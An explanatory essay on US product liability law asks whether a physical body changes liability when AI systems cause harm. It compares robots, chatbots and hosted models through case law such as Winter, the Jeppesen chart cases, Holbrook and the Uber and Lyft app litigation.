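# Does embodiment change liability for autonomous AI failures under product liability law?

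## What does product liability ask, and why might a body matter?

Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries that defective products cause. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it in cases about solid objects such as cars, soda bottles and power tools. AI can cause physical injury with or without such an object. A delivery robot can run into someone on the pavement, and a chatbot can lead someone to take the wrong dose of a drug.

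Embodied AI acts through a physical machine it controls, such as a robot or a self-driving car. Disembodied AI acts only through text, images, code or network commands. It includes software agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves. Judges did not develop product liability law around this distinction, so if a body changes the outcome of a lawsuit, it does so through older rules not written for AI.

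### Negligence and strict liability

Someone injured by a product can usually sue on two theories, negligence and strict liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, so the claimant has to show what the maker did wrong, such as skipping a test or ignoring complaints. Under strict liability, the maker is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if the maker took all reasonable care. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

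Neither theory was much help to consumers in the nineteenth century. As Clune (2024) recounts in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, an injured person could not sue a manufacturer even for negligence without a contract with it, and a customer's contract was normally with the shop. New York's highest court dropped that requirement in 1916, in a case about a Buick. Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California argued for strict liability in 1944, in a case against a Coca-Cola bottler. His court adopted it in 1963, in a case about a power tool that had let a piece of wood strike the man using it, and almost every state followed within a few years.

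Courts adopted strict liability for practical reasons, which Sharkey (2024) sets out in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. A manufacturer can test its product and track failures far better than its customers can. It can also insure against injuries or spread their cost over everyone who buys the product. Customers can seldom find out what went wrong inside a factory. These reasons apply equally to a company that sells the same software to millions of people, so if software falls outside strict liability, there must be another explanation.

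### What counts as a defect

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the maker's design. For example, one soda bottle in a large batch has a hairline crack and explodes in a customer's face. A product has a warning defect when instructions about a risk the maker could foresee are missing or inadequate, as when a drain cleaner's label doesn't say that mixing it with bleach gives off poisonous gas.

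A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every unit shares it. The leading Californian example is a high-lift loader, a machine of some 17,000 pounds that raises building materials on forks. Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator and lifting lumber on sloping ground when his coworkers saw the load begin to tip and shouted at him to jump. He did, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His expert witness testified that the loader's base was too narrow and that it needed outriggers, mechanical arms that brace a machine against the ground. No inspection of that one loader would have turned up anything amiss, because it was exactly what the manufacturer had meant to build. The jury found for the defendants by ten votes to two. The Supreme Court of California, in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), reversed because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong definition of a defect.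 (It did not hold that the loader was defective.)

The kind of defect a claimant alleges can decide the case. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter for law students, reprints a 2007 decision in which the Supreme Court of Texas reversed a $215,380 verdict for the owner of a Ford truck and ordered a new trial. The jury had found a manufacturing defect without being asked whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. If it did not, the complaint was about the design, and in Texas a design claim requires proof of a safer alternative. Copies of a program are normally identical, so most complaints about an AI system will concern its design or its warnings.

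When a whole design is alleged to be defective, the jury has no good unit to compare with the bad one. In *Barker* the court approved two tests for such cases. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a normal or foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test (elsewhere "risk-utility"), it is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers. *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, treats these as alternatives, so a claimant can win on either one. Having a second test can help a claimant when the danger is obvious. The *Barker* court had held in 1972 that a rotary mower with an unguarded hole could be defective, although anyone could see the hole. People expect a visible hole above a blade to be dangerous, so the maker might have avoided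 liability if consumer expectations were the only test.

The risk-benefit test brings strict liability close to negligence. To decide whether a loader should have had outriggers, jurors weigh the cost of outriggers against the accidents they would have prevented. They would weigh nearly the same things to decide whether a careful company would have fitted them. Clune writes that the test "closely mirrors" negligence standards, and Sharkey calls it "negligence-inflected". The court in *Barker* insisted that the two still differ, because jurors are to judge the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct. That difference is smallest where the claimant must also show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer, feasible design that the maker could have used. By Clune's count, about half the states have dropped or restricted the consumer expectations test. Sharkey reports that most courts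 now apply some form of risk-utility to design claims, though the strictest version of the alternative-design requirement has not spread widely.

Strict liability may therefore help claimants less in AI cases than its name implies. A claim over a chatbot's bad answer is a design-defect claim, and so is a claim over a robot's bad turn. In a state that uses the risk-utility test, both claimants will end up arguing about whether a better design was available. Strict liability still reaches more defendants than negligence does, because it covers a retailer that sold the product without being careless.

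### The two Restatements

Two short passages from the Restatements frame most disputes over what a product is. Restatements are summaries of judge-made law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes for courts. The American Law Institute (2025) describes them as reflecting the law "as it presently stands or might appropriately be stated by a court". A Restatement is not binding until a court or legislature adopts it, although Gonzaga University School of Law's guide *Restatements* notes that judges usually give it more weight than other commentary. States can also adopt only part of a Restatement. California, for example, accepted strict liability but rejected the words "unreasonably dangerous", which were at issue in the *Barker* appeal.

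Those words come from section 402A of the Second Restatement, published in 1965. It applies when a business that deals in a kind of product sells one "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" or to that person's property. If the product arrives without substantial change and physically harms the person or the property, the seller is liable, even if the seller "has exercised all possible care in the preparation and sale of his ...". The injured person need not have bought anything from that seller.

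Section 402A does not define "product", but its official comments give examples. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit pointed out that these examples are physical items, such as a car, a tyre, a gas stove, a chair and an insecticide.

Section 19 of the Third Restatement, from 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Electricity and real property also count when the context of their distribution and use is "sufficiently analogous to the distribution ..." for the rules to make sense. The section excludes services, "even when provided commercially", and human blood and tissue.

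A tangible object sold in a shop therefore qualifies as a product with almost no argument, while an intangible one must be analogous to a tangible product and not appear to be a service. Judges decide how far the analogy extends. In an opinion that does not bind later courts, the Third Circuit declined to extend it to a formula that scores defendants' risk for pretrial release.

### Which systems have a body

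It is usually easy to tell whether an AI system is a robot. Ryan Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) uses a standard engineering definition of a robot as something that senses the world, processes what it senses, and acts on the world. A laptop with a camera senses and processes but does not act, because Calo does not count merely providing information in a readable form as acting. A remote-controlled car with a camera senses and acts, but the person holding the controller does the processing.

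A teddy bear with a chatbot inside is tangible property, and section 19 plainly covers it. But if the model only talks, it controls no machine in the relevant sense, because a loudspeaker is no more a body than a screen is, and it can harm a child only through words. The AI is therefore disembodied, even though it comes in a physical package. If the model also moved a pair of motorised arms, the AI would be embodied with respect to the arms.

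A warehouse robot's model, by contrast, may run in a data centre hundreds of miles away and send steering commands over the internet. Calo discussed this arrangement in 2015 under the name "cloud robotics". It is embodied AI because the model acts through a machine it controls, wherever the chips are. Yet the company that runs the model may never have touched the robot. That company is a component supplier, because another company builds its model into a finished product. If someone sues, it will probably answer that it sold a service rather than a product.

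### Calo's prediction and Balkin's reply

Calo defined robots in order to make a prediction about the law's tolerance of faulty software. In the early days of personal computing, glitchy computers ran programs from many different developers, and courts moved quickly to limit liability. They enforced warranty terms that favoured sellers and refused tort claims for purely financial loss. Calo remarks that few people would think of suing Microsoft or Dell because Word froze and lost their manuscript. Congress then protected internet platforms through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating them as the publishers of what their users post.

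Calo argued that lawmakers and judges could be this generous because only information was at stake. Robots also run on code that can come from anywhere and that nobody can test completely, but they can physically injure people. Courts had already let tort claims proceed where a software glitch injured someone. He thought Congress would find it hard to immunise the makers of robotic platforms when people were getting hurt and the free-speech arguments behind section 230 were mostly irrelevant. He concluded that the existing compromises "will plausibly unwind in the coming decades".

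He did not think a body would solve every problem for claimants. In one of his examples, a customer buys a design file, prints a toothbrush from it at home, and cuts their gums on it. The injury is physical, but the flaw is in the file, and a court might well decide that a file is not a product. He also had reservations about the change, because he thought robotics needed an open ecosystem, in which people build on each other's code, as much as the internet had.

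The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow objected to treating robots as special. According to the University of Washington's account of the article, he could think of no legal principle for robots that would not be equally useful for computers.

Jack Balkin's *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) puts that doubt in more legal terms. Balkin observes that computers have always had bodies, and a dropped laptop can break a toe. Calo worries about harm that comes from programming and from interaction with the surroundings, and that harm may be physical, emotional or financial. Balkin therefore declines to draw a sharp line between robots and AI agents. A smart home that sets the temperature, orders the groceries and briefs its owner on the day has both physical and economic effects. Trading algorithms that destabilise a securities market could be catastrophic without physically injuring anyone. Balkin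 sees a deeper problem, which arises with or without a body, in deciding who should answer for behaviour that nobody predicted in systems that many people have built and keep updating.

According to Balkin, physical injury stands out to lawyers because judges and Congress had already limited liability for other kinds of injury. The law drew this distinction independently of robots, which happen to fall on the physical-injury side of it.

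Calo and Balkin disagree less than this suggests. Calo concedes that there is no sharp line between robots and other software. He imagines a projected figure that walks around a room, talks to visitors and orders takeaway food on credit, and he says it would take "a somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that the system acts on the world. But he starts from what robots are like and asks how the law will have to respond, while Balkin starts from the law and thinks a body could matter less whenever judges or legislators change the old legal distinctions. Balkin's explanation is better, but it doesn't refute Calo's forecast, because someone who is physically injured has to sue under the existing rules.

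### Four places where a body could change a case

If Balkin is right, the thing to look at is the particular old rules. Four of them matter most.

- The product question is the threshold question whether the thing that caused harm is a "product" in law. Strict liability depends on it. A machine passes easily, while software has to rely on the analogy in section 19.
- The kind of harm matters because section 402A covers physical harm to people and property. Software failures often cost only money or data, and under the economic loss rule a claimant usually cannot recover in tort for financial loss without injury to a person or to other property.
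- Defences based on speech are available when the harm came through words. The Third Circuit thought that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious problems under the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. A robot arm gives its maker little to work with here. The usual remedy for bad speech is more speech, Calo writes, but "the solution to arson is not more fire".
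- Ease of proof might favour the victim of a machine, which leaves a scene with witnesses and damaged parts. But it might not. Calo points out that a small difference in code can make two robots of the same build behave quite differently, so staring at the wreck may not help much.

These can favor different sides in the same case. The maker of the talking teddy bear would have trouble denying that it sold a product, but might still have a good argument about speech.

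### One mistake in three versions

Suppose a man has a prescription for methotrexate, a drug that people with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week and that can kill them if they take it every day. An AI model misreads "weekly" on the prescription as "daily". The model and the mistake are the same in each of the following versions.

1. A pill-dispensing robot on his kitchen counter holds the tablets. The model sets its schedule, and every morning the robot drops a dose into a cup. He swallows what is in the cup.
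2. He asks a chatbot on his phone how often to take the drug. It answers that he should take one dose a day, and he counts out the tablets himself.
3. A software agent looks after his repeat prescriptions. It enters a daily schedule in a pharmacy's online order form, and the pharmacy posts him a box of sachets, one for each morning.

In every version he is in hospital within weeks. The example is realistic. *Artificial Intelligence in Health*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes lawsuits over consumer health apps and chatbot exchanges in which some claimants have pleaded product liability.

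The versions also differ in whether a person makes a decision between the model's mistake and the harm. With the robot, nobody does before the tablets reach the cup. The chatbot's user chooses to follow its answer, and the agent's order passes through a pharmacy whose staff might have caught the error. Such an intervening decision can matter for causation, whether or not there is a robot. In *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed the claim over the risk-scoring formula and gave as a further ground that a judge remained free to disregard the score. The Third Circuit affirmed without reaching that point.

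The agent's version can also end without an injury. A pharmacist notices the schedule after the box has gone out and calls in time. The man throws the sachets away and loses only what he paid for them.

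## Is software without a body a product?

If the man with the methotrexate sues the company that made the pill dispenser, he can go straight to proving it was defective, because nobody will seriously dispute that the dispenser is a product. If he took the same doses on a chatbot's advice and wants to use strict liability, he first has to show that the chatbot is a product. If he can't, he can still sue for negligence.

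American judges had practice with this question long before anyone sued over AI, because books and maps can also injure people who believe them.

### The mushroom guide and the flight chart

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts went picking with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They relied on its descriptions to decide which mushrooms were safe, ate what they had picked, and both needed liver transplants. They sued G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had neither written nor edited the book but had bought copies from a British publisher and sold them in the United States. A shop that sold a defective drill could not avoid strict liability by showing that someone else had made it. But the trial judge ruled for Putnam without a trial, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit affirmed.

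In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Sneed (1991) wrote for the court that the paper and print of a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets may be a product, but the ideas and expression in it are not. On this reasoning, strict liability could cover a reader poisoned by the glue in a book's binding but not one poisoned by following its advice. Sneed worried most about the effect on writers. He quoted a New York court that had asked whether any author would want to write about cutting trees or keeping bees if injured readers could recover without proving fault. The claimants proposed a narrower rule, limited to books that give instructions for dangerous physical activities. Sneed rejected it because he saw no way to distinguish "How To Exercise Properly" from "How To Live A Good Life". He also rejected the negligence claim, holding that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

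The claimants had a better argument from aviation. Jeppesen & Company published charts that pilots follow when they land, and four appellate decisions had treated such charts as products. One of those decisions concerned a Fluor Corporation jet that hit Johnson Hill, less than two miles from Adirondack Airport in New York, on a snowy night in December 1972, killing everyone on board. Jeppesen's chart left out the hill, which was the highest point in the area at 2,257 feet. The chart did show a neighbouring hill of 1,991 feet, which the jet was high enough to clear at about 2,140 feet.

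The jury found that the crew, who had gone below the permitted minimum altitude, were entirely to blame and that Jeppesen had not been negligent. The trial judge had kept strict liability from the jury, believing it covered only things that are dangerous in themselves, such as explosives. The California Court of Appeal reversed. Gates (1985), in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co*, conceded that a sheet of paper might not be dangerous, but found it hard to imagine a commodity "with more inherent lethal potential" than a navigation aid that omits the highest ground near the runway. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the chart was defective. Fluor had lost completely on negligence and got a second chance because a chart is a product, which suggests how much the product question can matter.

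Gates thought a court should look to the reasons for strict liability rather than to a dictionary. He adopted another appeals court's reasoning that an architect draws plans for one client, whereas Jeppesen printed thousands of charts and sold them to anyone who wanted them. Jeppesen's production manual also gave chart compilers as little discretion as possible, and under its rules the chart should have shown Johnson Hill.

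Sneed did not dispute any of this. He called the charts "highly technical tools" and compared them to a compass, and he compared the mushroom guide to a book on how to use one. He added in a footnote that a compass can be defective without exploding in someone's hand, because it can malfunction and lead its owner over a cliff.

Sharkey calls the distinction hair-splitting, and it is thin. Publishers mass-produced both the chart and the mushroom guide on paper, and both described natural features to people who could die if the description was wrong. A forager compares a mushroom with a page much as a pilot uses a chart. Sneed's fear of strict liability for ideas explains the result better than his compass analogy does. On either explanation, physical form did not decide these cases, because the guide was as tangible as the chart, yet courts treated only the chart as a product.

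After comparing the chart to a compass, Sneed suggested in a single sentence that software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be another good analogy. He did not need that remark to decide a case about a book, so it is not binding. It is also hard to apply to AI. Sharkey notes that an AI system has already put someone in hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom, and she asks whether its output was more like the chart or the book.

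### Early decisions on software

For a long time, courts seldom had to decide whether software was a product. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which takes the defendants' side, contract law governed consumers' disputes over software almost exclusively for nearly fifty years. When claimants did plead product liability, courts tended to reject those claims. The law firm Reed Smith summarises their reasons: software is intangible, companies often license it rather than sell it, and its failures look more like bad service than bad manufacturing.

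The Third Circuit's decision in *Rodgers v. Christie* looks like the worst one for anyone suing over an algorithm. After a New Jersey court released a man before trial, he allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son. She brought product liability claims against the foundation responsible for the Public Safety Assessment, the state's risk-scoring formula. The Third Circuit held that the formula was not a product because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and because the formula was neither tangible nor "remotely" analogous to something tangible.

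But Rodgers did not dispute that the formula was never distributed commercially, and that was enough to defeat her claim. The formula's lack of a physical device also counted against her. On tangibility she argued only that the formula made the release system unsafe, and the court answered that the statute covers defective products, not everything that causes harm. The appeals judges therefore never heard a serious argument that a formula can be a product, and the case is weak authority on a chatbot that a company sells to millions of subscribers.

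A California case about drug information went the other way. Kathleen Hardin lost her sight and suffered severe scarring after she took lamotrigine, which can cause a dangerous skin reaction. Wolters Kluwer Health, a publisher, had written an eight-section leaflet that mentioned the reaction, but the leaflet that came with her prescription did not. The Safeway pharmacy printed its leaflets using software from PDX. In 2005 PDX changed the software to print only the full version. Safeway wanted a shorter one, and PDX provided a five-section version without the warning after Safeway agreed to release PDX from liability and indemnify it.

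Hardin sued both companies. The trial court threw out her claims against the publisher, which had written the warning, because writing the leaflets was protected speech and the publisher owed her no duty. It refused to throw out her claims against PDX, whose software had cut the warning, because they concerned the reprogramming of the software rather than the distribution of somebody else's words. Siggins (2014), in *Hardin v. PDX, Inc*, affirmed for the California Court of Appeal, and the action against PDX for negligence and product liability went ahead.

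No machine touched Hardin, so the case is useful to someone hurt by disembodied software, but only to a limited extent. PDX had filed a special early motion that California allows against lawsuits aimed at free speech, and a claimant can survive it with a minimal showing of merit. Siggins also reasoned mainly about negligence. He explained that a company that takes on a task meant to protect other people must perform it with care, and that this duty would apply to PDX whether it had supplied a product or a service.

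In *Corley v. Stryker Corp et al*, in the Western District of Louisiana, the software was used to design a physical object. The claimant had a knee replacement in 2009 and alleged that her surgeon had used a ShapeMatch Cutting Guide, which shows where to mark and cut the bone. Stryker designed each guide for one patient, with software that turned scans into a surgical plan. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration notified doctors of a recall because a software defect could produce guides that did not match the plan. After a hearing in February 2014, the court denied Stryker's motion to dismiss but let the claimant amend her complaint and left Stryker free to seek dismissal again, so the order committed the court to very little. The claimant could point to the guide as the product, so she did not have to show that software alone counts as one.

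### A program inside a machine

*Holbrook v. Prodomax* is the clearest example of how a physical device can settle whether software is a product. In 2015, a maintenance technician at a factory that made trailer hitches climbed over a wall into one section of a robotic assembly line without activating the safety measures. A robot from the next section entered, as programmed, and crushed her. Her estate argued that the program should have protected her.

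A Michigan statute abolishes ordinary negligence claims wherever product liability applies and gives defendants some extra defences. The defendants therefore wanted the program to count as a product and the estate did not, the reverse of the usual positions. In 2021 a federal judge sided with the defendants on this point at summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence before trial. The judge reasoned that the line was clearly a product and the robots could not have moved without the program, so a complaint about the program was a complaint about the line's design. The judge added that the program "need not qualify as a product itself".

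Alexander and Stegmaier (2021), who defend companies in such cases, described the Prodomax decision as probably the first to recognise software as a product under a state's product liability law, though they noted that the judge did not say so explicitly. The estate had argued that the programming was a service and that section 19 requires something tangible. Both arguments failed because Michigan's statute is very broad. One defendant, the parent company of the technician's employer, left the case because it was neither a manufacturer nor a seller. Prodomax, which had built the line, remained a defendant because it could have foreseen that workers would climb the walls.

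According to Segura and Lanphear, Uber agreed that its app was not a product but still argued that Ohio's product liability statute eliminated a negligence claim about the app's design. In July 2025, a federal judge referred the question to the Ohio Supreme Court. Companies sometimes want product liability law to apply to their software, so a ruling that software is a product does not always help the injured person.

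The device was decisive in *Holbrook*, and it gave the claimant in *Corley* a product on which to base a claim. But in *Holbrook*, Prodomax had built the whole line. If a separate company had supplied only the program, the estate might have faced the question of whether the supplier of an intangible part can be liable. Sharkey thinks it can. She relies on the Supreme Court of California, which has held component suppliers strictly liable because they are part of the enterprise that makes the product and may be the only member of it that an injured person can reach. Alexander and Stegmaier reply that software a company provides for a product is almost never considered a component of it.

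### The fifty states

With so few appellate decisions, much depends on the state. In *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs*, Lubin (2025) reviewed case law in all fifty states to see whether they had adopted the Restatement's definition of a product and how courts had applied it to software. Some states tie the word "product" to tangibility, some define it more broadly, and some do not define it at all. Lubin found "widespread doctrinal inconsistencies", particularly over software embedded in a device and software that a company runs in the cloud. Robots usually rely on software of these two kinds, so having a body does not guarantee a clear answer in every state.

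Lubin thinks the United States is failing to modernise its law. The defence lawyer Bexis (2023) was happier with the results of his own fifty-state survey, and reported that people who wanted to expand liability had not been very successful. Segura and Lanphear, writing on the same blog, describe a run of more recent rulings in favour of claimants against social media companies, a dating app and a chatbot company. Nearly all of these came on motions to dismiss, where the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. Sanchez (2026), in *Are Apps Products?*, finds that trial courts still give inconsistent answers on whether apps are products because they have no guiding authority.

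### The competing tests

Courts are inconsistent partly because they use different tests. To compare the tests, suppose the pill dispenser's maker buys the scheduling model from another company, which runs it in a data centre. The man might have a claim against that company or, in the chatbot version of the story, against the company behind the chatbot.

Under a strict tangibility test, he loses the product question against both. He still wins it against the dispenser's maker, and he can try to hold the model's supplier liable through the argument about components. Bexis (2022) finds support for this test in neighbouring areas of law. A federal appeals court held in 2012 that source code was not "goods" under a statute on stolen property, and another held in 2016 that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things. However, neither statute concerns who should pay for an injury. The test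 is predictable, but its weakness is that whether the same code counts as a product depends on how it is packaged.

Other courts ask whether the software is analogous to a tangible thing, as section 19 allows. In the social media litigation, a federal judge in California compared the platforms to physical products one feature at a time, while a federal judge in Florida considered the dating app as a whole. This test favours treating the dispenser's model as a product, because the model does the job of a mechanical timer. Most software that controls a machine resembles some older mechanical part. The chatbot's missing safety features might also have a physical counterpart, such as a childproof cap. But the only obvious counterpart to the sentence that told the man to take one tablet a day is a sentence in a book, and *Winter* weighs against treating that as a product. The analogy test does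 not mention embodiment, but it tends to favour people injured by machines.

A test based on mass distribution tends the opposite way. It comes from the chart cases, and Sharkey notes that the Third Restatement draws a similar line between mass-marketed and custom-made software. A popular chatbot easily passes because everyone gets the same underlying model. A program written for a single factory's robots, like the one in *Holbrook*, looks more like the architect's plans. Someone crushed by a robot could therefore have a claim that fails the test, while a chatbot user's claim passes. One California state court has resisted this reasoning in the social media cases because users of the same algorithm experience it differently, and the same objection could apply to chatbots. A bigger problem is that publishers also mass-produce books, so the test can't explain why the mushroom hunters lost.

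Sharkey proposes that courts ask whether strict liability would serve its purposes in the case at hand, rather than what software resembles. Besides the familiar concerns about proof and spreading the cost, a court would consider whether the maker produced and marketed the software on a mass scale and whether liability would lead to safer design. Her proposal has some support in the Third Restatement, under which courts should consider the policies behind strict liability when the definition of a product does not settle the matter. Courts have already reasoned this way about services. A federal court in Hawaii held that scuba lessons were not a product, in part because the school marketed them to a small group rather than the general public. An Ohio court reasoned similarly about a one-off swimming pool, even though a pool is tangible.

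Under her approach, the chatbot and the dispenser's model are both products, and having a body doesn't affect whether software counts as one. The exceptions would be systems built for one customer, such as an agent that a law firm has trained on its own files. Her final suggestion goes further and puts liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could most easily have prevented the accident. She finds a version of this in *Brookes v. Lyft*, where a Lyft driver hit a pedestrian, who blamed the app for requiring the driver to look away from the road. The Florida court treated the app as a product even though it controlled no machine, largely because Lyft was best placed to control the risk.

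Her proposal fits the history of strict liability better than the tangibility test does, but it has two problems. It gives judges little help in states whose statutes define products as "tangible," since a court can consider policy only where the definition leaves the question open. It also moves questions that usually come late in a case, such as who could have prevented the accident, to the start, before the parties have exchanged any evidence. That makes early rulings harder to predict, and predictability is the tangibility test's main advantage.

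### Should the line stay?

The case for keeping it begins with Sneed, who accepted that strict liability can discourage innovation in ordinary products and thought this was justified. He found losing "the latest ideas and theories" far more disturbing. Strict liability for chatbots could cause a similar loss. A company that is strictly liable for every wrong answer about a drug may have its chatbot refuse to discuss drugs, leaving the many people who would have got a correct answer with none.

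The other worry is the scale of liability, since one mistake in a program reaches every copy at once. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, complains that most American proposals define how careful a developer must be but neglect what happens after a finding of liability. In a longer article, Musser compares CrowdStrike, a security company that appears to have rushed out an update without testing it, with the NotPetya attack, in which state-backed hackers slipped malware into software made by a Ukrainian company. Most people would blame CrowdStrike more than the Ukrainian company, but under strict liability, how careful a company was is not supposed to matter. Alexander and Stegmaier add that software mostly replaces things people used to do, such as driving or reading X-rays, and the law judged those people by whether they acted reasonably.

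Classifying software as a product would leave other limits on liability in place, which is a fairly good answer to the worry about scale. Claimants must still prove a defect and causation, and the economic loss rule bars product liability claims by most victims of a failed update because they lose only money. Under a risk-utility test, a software maker would also seldom be liable for a design that no reasonable company could have improved.

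The argument about ideas is harder to answer. Courts can protect a system's words from product liability and still allow claims about how the system works, as the trial court did in *Hardin* and a federal judge later did with a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. That is enough for a claimant who complains about a missing age check, but it doesn't much help the man with the methotrexate, because the words themselves harmed him. He can argue that asking for a single number and acting on it is closer to reading a compass than to reading a book about one. But the same chatbot can also discuss Shakespeare's sonnets, and a court that called the whole chatbot a product would need a reason to exclude that conversation.

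## Does supplying AI as a service take it outside product liability?

Even if a court accepts that software can be a product, the company whose model set the pill dispenser's schedule can argue that it provided a service. It kept the model on its own computers and sent out schedules on request, without handing over any software. If the court agreed, the man with the methotrexate would have to prove negligence, because services fall outside section 19.

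### The argument for calling it a service

Unlike a company that sells drills, a company that hosts an AI model gives nothing up when it supplies a customer. Customers pay by the month or by usage, under a licence that lets them send requests and receive answers. They never hold a copy of the model, so they have nothing to return when the subscription ends.

Hosted models also change over time, which makes strict liability harder to apply because it depends on a product's condition when it left the seller. In Missouri, the claimant's harm must come from a defect that "existed when the product was sold", a rule the Missouri Court of Appeals repeated in *Rochelle Ameer vs. Lyft, Inc* (2025), a case about the Lyft app. But a provider may replace its model several times between a customer signing up and an accident. Ian Stewart, a defence lawyer writing for the insurance-claims organisation CLM,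 sees the same difficulty in household robots that keep learning after delivery. He asks what "design" the claimant is attacking if a robot's decision-making has changed since the purchase.

If a pharmacist had misread the prescription, the man would normally have had to prove negligence, because pharmacists provide a professional service. A model that reads one patient's prescription and writes that patient's schedule does much the same job, so it seems odd for the same mistake to bring stricter liability only because software made it.

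Some trial judges have accepted a simpler version of the argument. In *Tentative Ruling*, a provisional decision in Los Angeles, Jaskol (2023) agreed with Lyft that its app was not a product because it was incidental to the service of arranging rides.

### How well the argument holds up

The absence of a sale matters least. More than fifty years ago, courts extended strict liability to businesses that lease goods. In *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), the Supreme Court of California applied it to Shell, which had leased out a tank truck whose ladder broke under a mechanic. Section 20 of the Third Restatement also covers companies that distribute products commercially without selling them, explicitly including lessors. In *Ameer*, the court accepted that a product need not be sold if its maker puts it on the market in some other way. Paying monthly for access to software looks much like leasing,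 although the subscriber, unlike someone who leases a truck, doesn't receive a physical object.

Hosting is therefore the harder point. Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California addressed part of it in *Pretrial Order No. 17* (2024), in litigation by passengers who said that Uber drivers had sexually assaulted them. Their complaint counted Uber's servers and algorithms as part of the app, along with the program on the passenger's phone. Breyer rejected their claim that a download is tangible because it has tiny physical effects on a phone, but he thought the app was close enough to a tangible product. He reasoned that if Uber had made a button that plugged into a phone and summoned a car, nobody would deny that the button was a product. He attributed Uber's contrary arguments to an "outdated fetishization of physical objects".

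That reasoning does not carry over neatly to a hosted model. Breyer relied on the fact that passengers download the app, and he added in a footnote that Uber's software might not be a product until a user does so. Someone who opens a chatbot in a web browser installs nothing, and neither does a robot company that sends requests to another company's model. His comparison with electricity helps them more. Electricity comes from a vast system that customers never own, yet courts in California and Texas treat it as a product once it enters the home. (Missouri's courts do not.)

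The better reply to the hosting point is that it would give companies less liability for keeping more control over their software, which would be strange because strict liability is partly meant to fall on whoever can best prevent accidents. A drill maker has to persuade thousands of owners to return a faulty drill, while a company that hosts a model can see what it has been doing and quickly withdraw a bad version from everyone. But control alone can't settle whether hosted AI is a product or a service, because a surgeon also keeps control throughout an operation, and surgery is still a service.

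A surgeon decides how to treat one patient, while a model's developer makes the important decisions once for all users, including what training data to use, what tests to run and what kinds of request the model should refuse. A hosted model therefore falls on the mass-produced side of the Third Restatement's line, even though its answers vary. The man with the methotrexate would have the strongest claim if he alleged a flaw that affects every user, such as the system's failure to compare schedules with the maximum safe dose.

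A provider's updates to its AI need not rule out product liability. Section 402A protects a seller when someone else substantially changes the product after the sale, such as an owner who takes the guard off a saw. That protection makes little sense for a provider that made the change itself. A court could treat each new version as newly supplied and ask whether the version that caused the harm was defective, though American courts have not settled on that rule for hosted AI. A robot that learns in someone's kitchen is harder to fit under this rule, but its maker designed the learning process and could have limited what the robot was able to learn. Herbosch (2025) similarly argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI in general mostly resembles traditional products and needs targeted changes to the law rather than a new system.

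The comparison with the pharmacist is the strongest part of the service argument, and the reply to it is only partial. When a pharmacist makes a mistake, a jury can ask whether that person was careful at that moment. When the model misread "weekly", there was no person whose care the jury could judge, so it has to examine how the company designed and tested the system, roughly as it would under the risk-utility test. But that overlap doesn't explain why software should face the stricter rule in cases where strict liability and negligence differ.

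Even if a hosted system is a product, some complaints about it will still concern a service. Breyer found that most of the defects the passengers alleged, such as poor background checks and slow customer support, concerned how Uber ran its service. The lack of video monitoring, or of an alert when a driver left the route, concerned the design of the app. He thought that without this distinction, strict liability would absorb the negligence claims. On the same reasoning, a missing dose limit in an AI system is a design problem, while a support team that ignores reports of wrong doses is a service problem.

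Breyer dismissed the passengers' product claims because the complaints did not describe the individual assaults, so nobody could tell whether a different design would have prevented them. He let the passengers try again. In July 2025, he allowed some product claims in a group of test cases to go ahead, according to Top Class Actions (2025).

### The fight over ride-hailing apps

Uber also argued that people use the app to get a ride, which is a service, and that courts do not apply strict liability to transactions whose main purpose is a service. The same argument had persuaded the judge in Los Angeles. Breyer answered that the cases behind this rule determine which companies are liable for a product, not whether something is a product. He used an example from an earlier California opinion, in which a passenger injured by a defect in an airliner can bring a strict liability claim against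 the manufacturer but not against the airline, because the airline is itself a user of the plane. Uber was in the manufacturer's position because it made the app.

Other courts have split. In St. Louis in 2020, two teenagers allegedly opened a Lyft account with a false name and an anonymous form of payment, then used it to lure a driver, Andrew Ameer, into a carjacking in which one of them shot and killed him. His mother sued Lyft over the app's lack of identity checks, alleging that Lyft already required identification from people who paid anonymously in other states. The trial court dismissed her claims, but the Missouri Court of Appeals reversed in March 2025. It found that the app had features of both a product and a service and declined to force it into an existing category. Under the ruling, a claimant can sue over such an app if it is similar enough to a tangible product and the harm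 came from the app itself rather than from the company's services.

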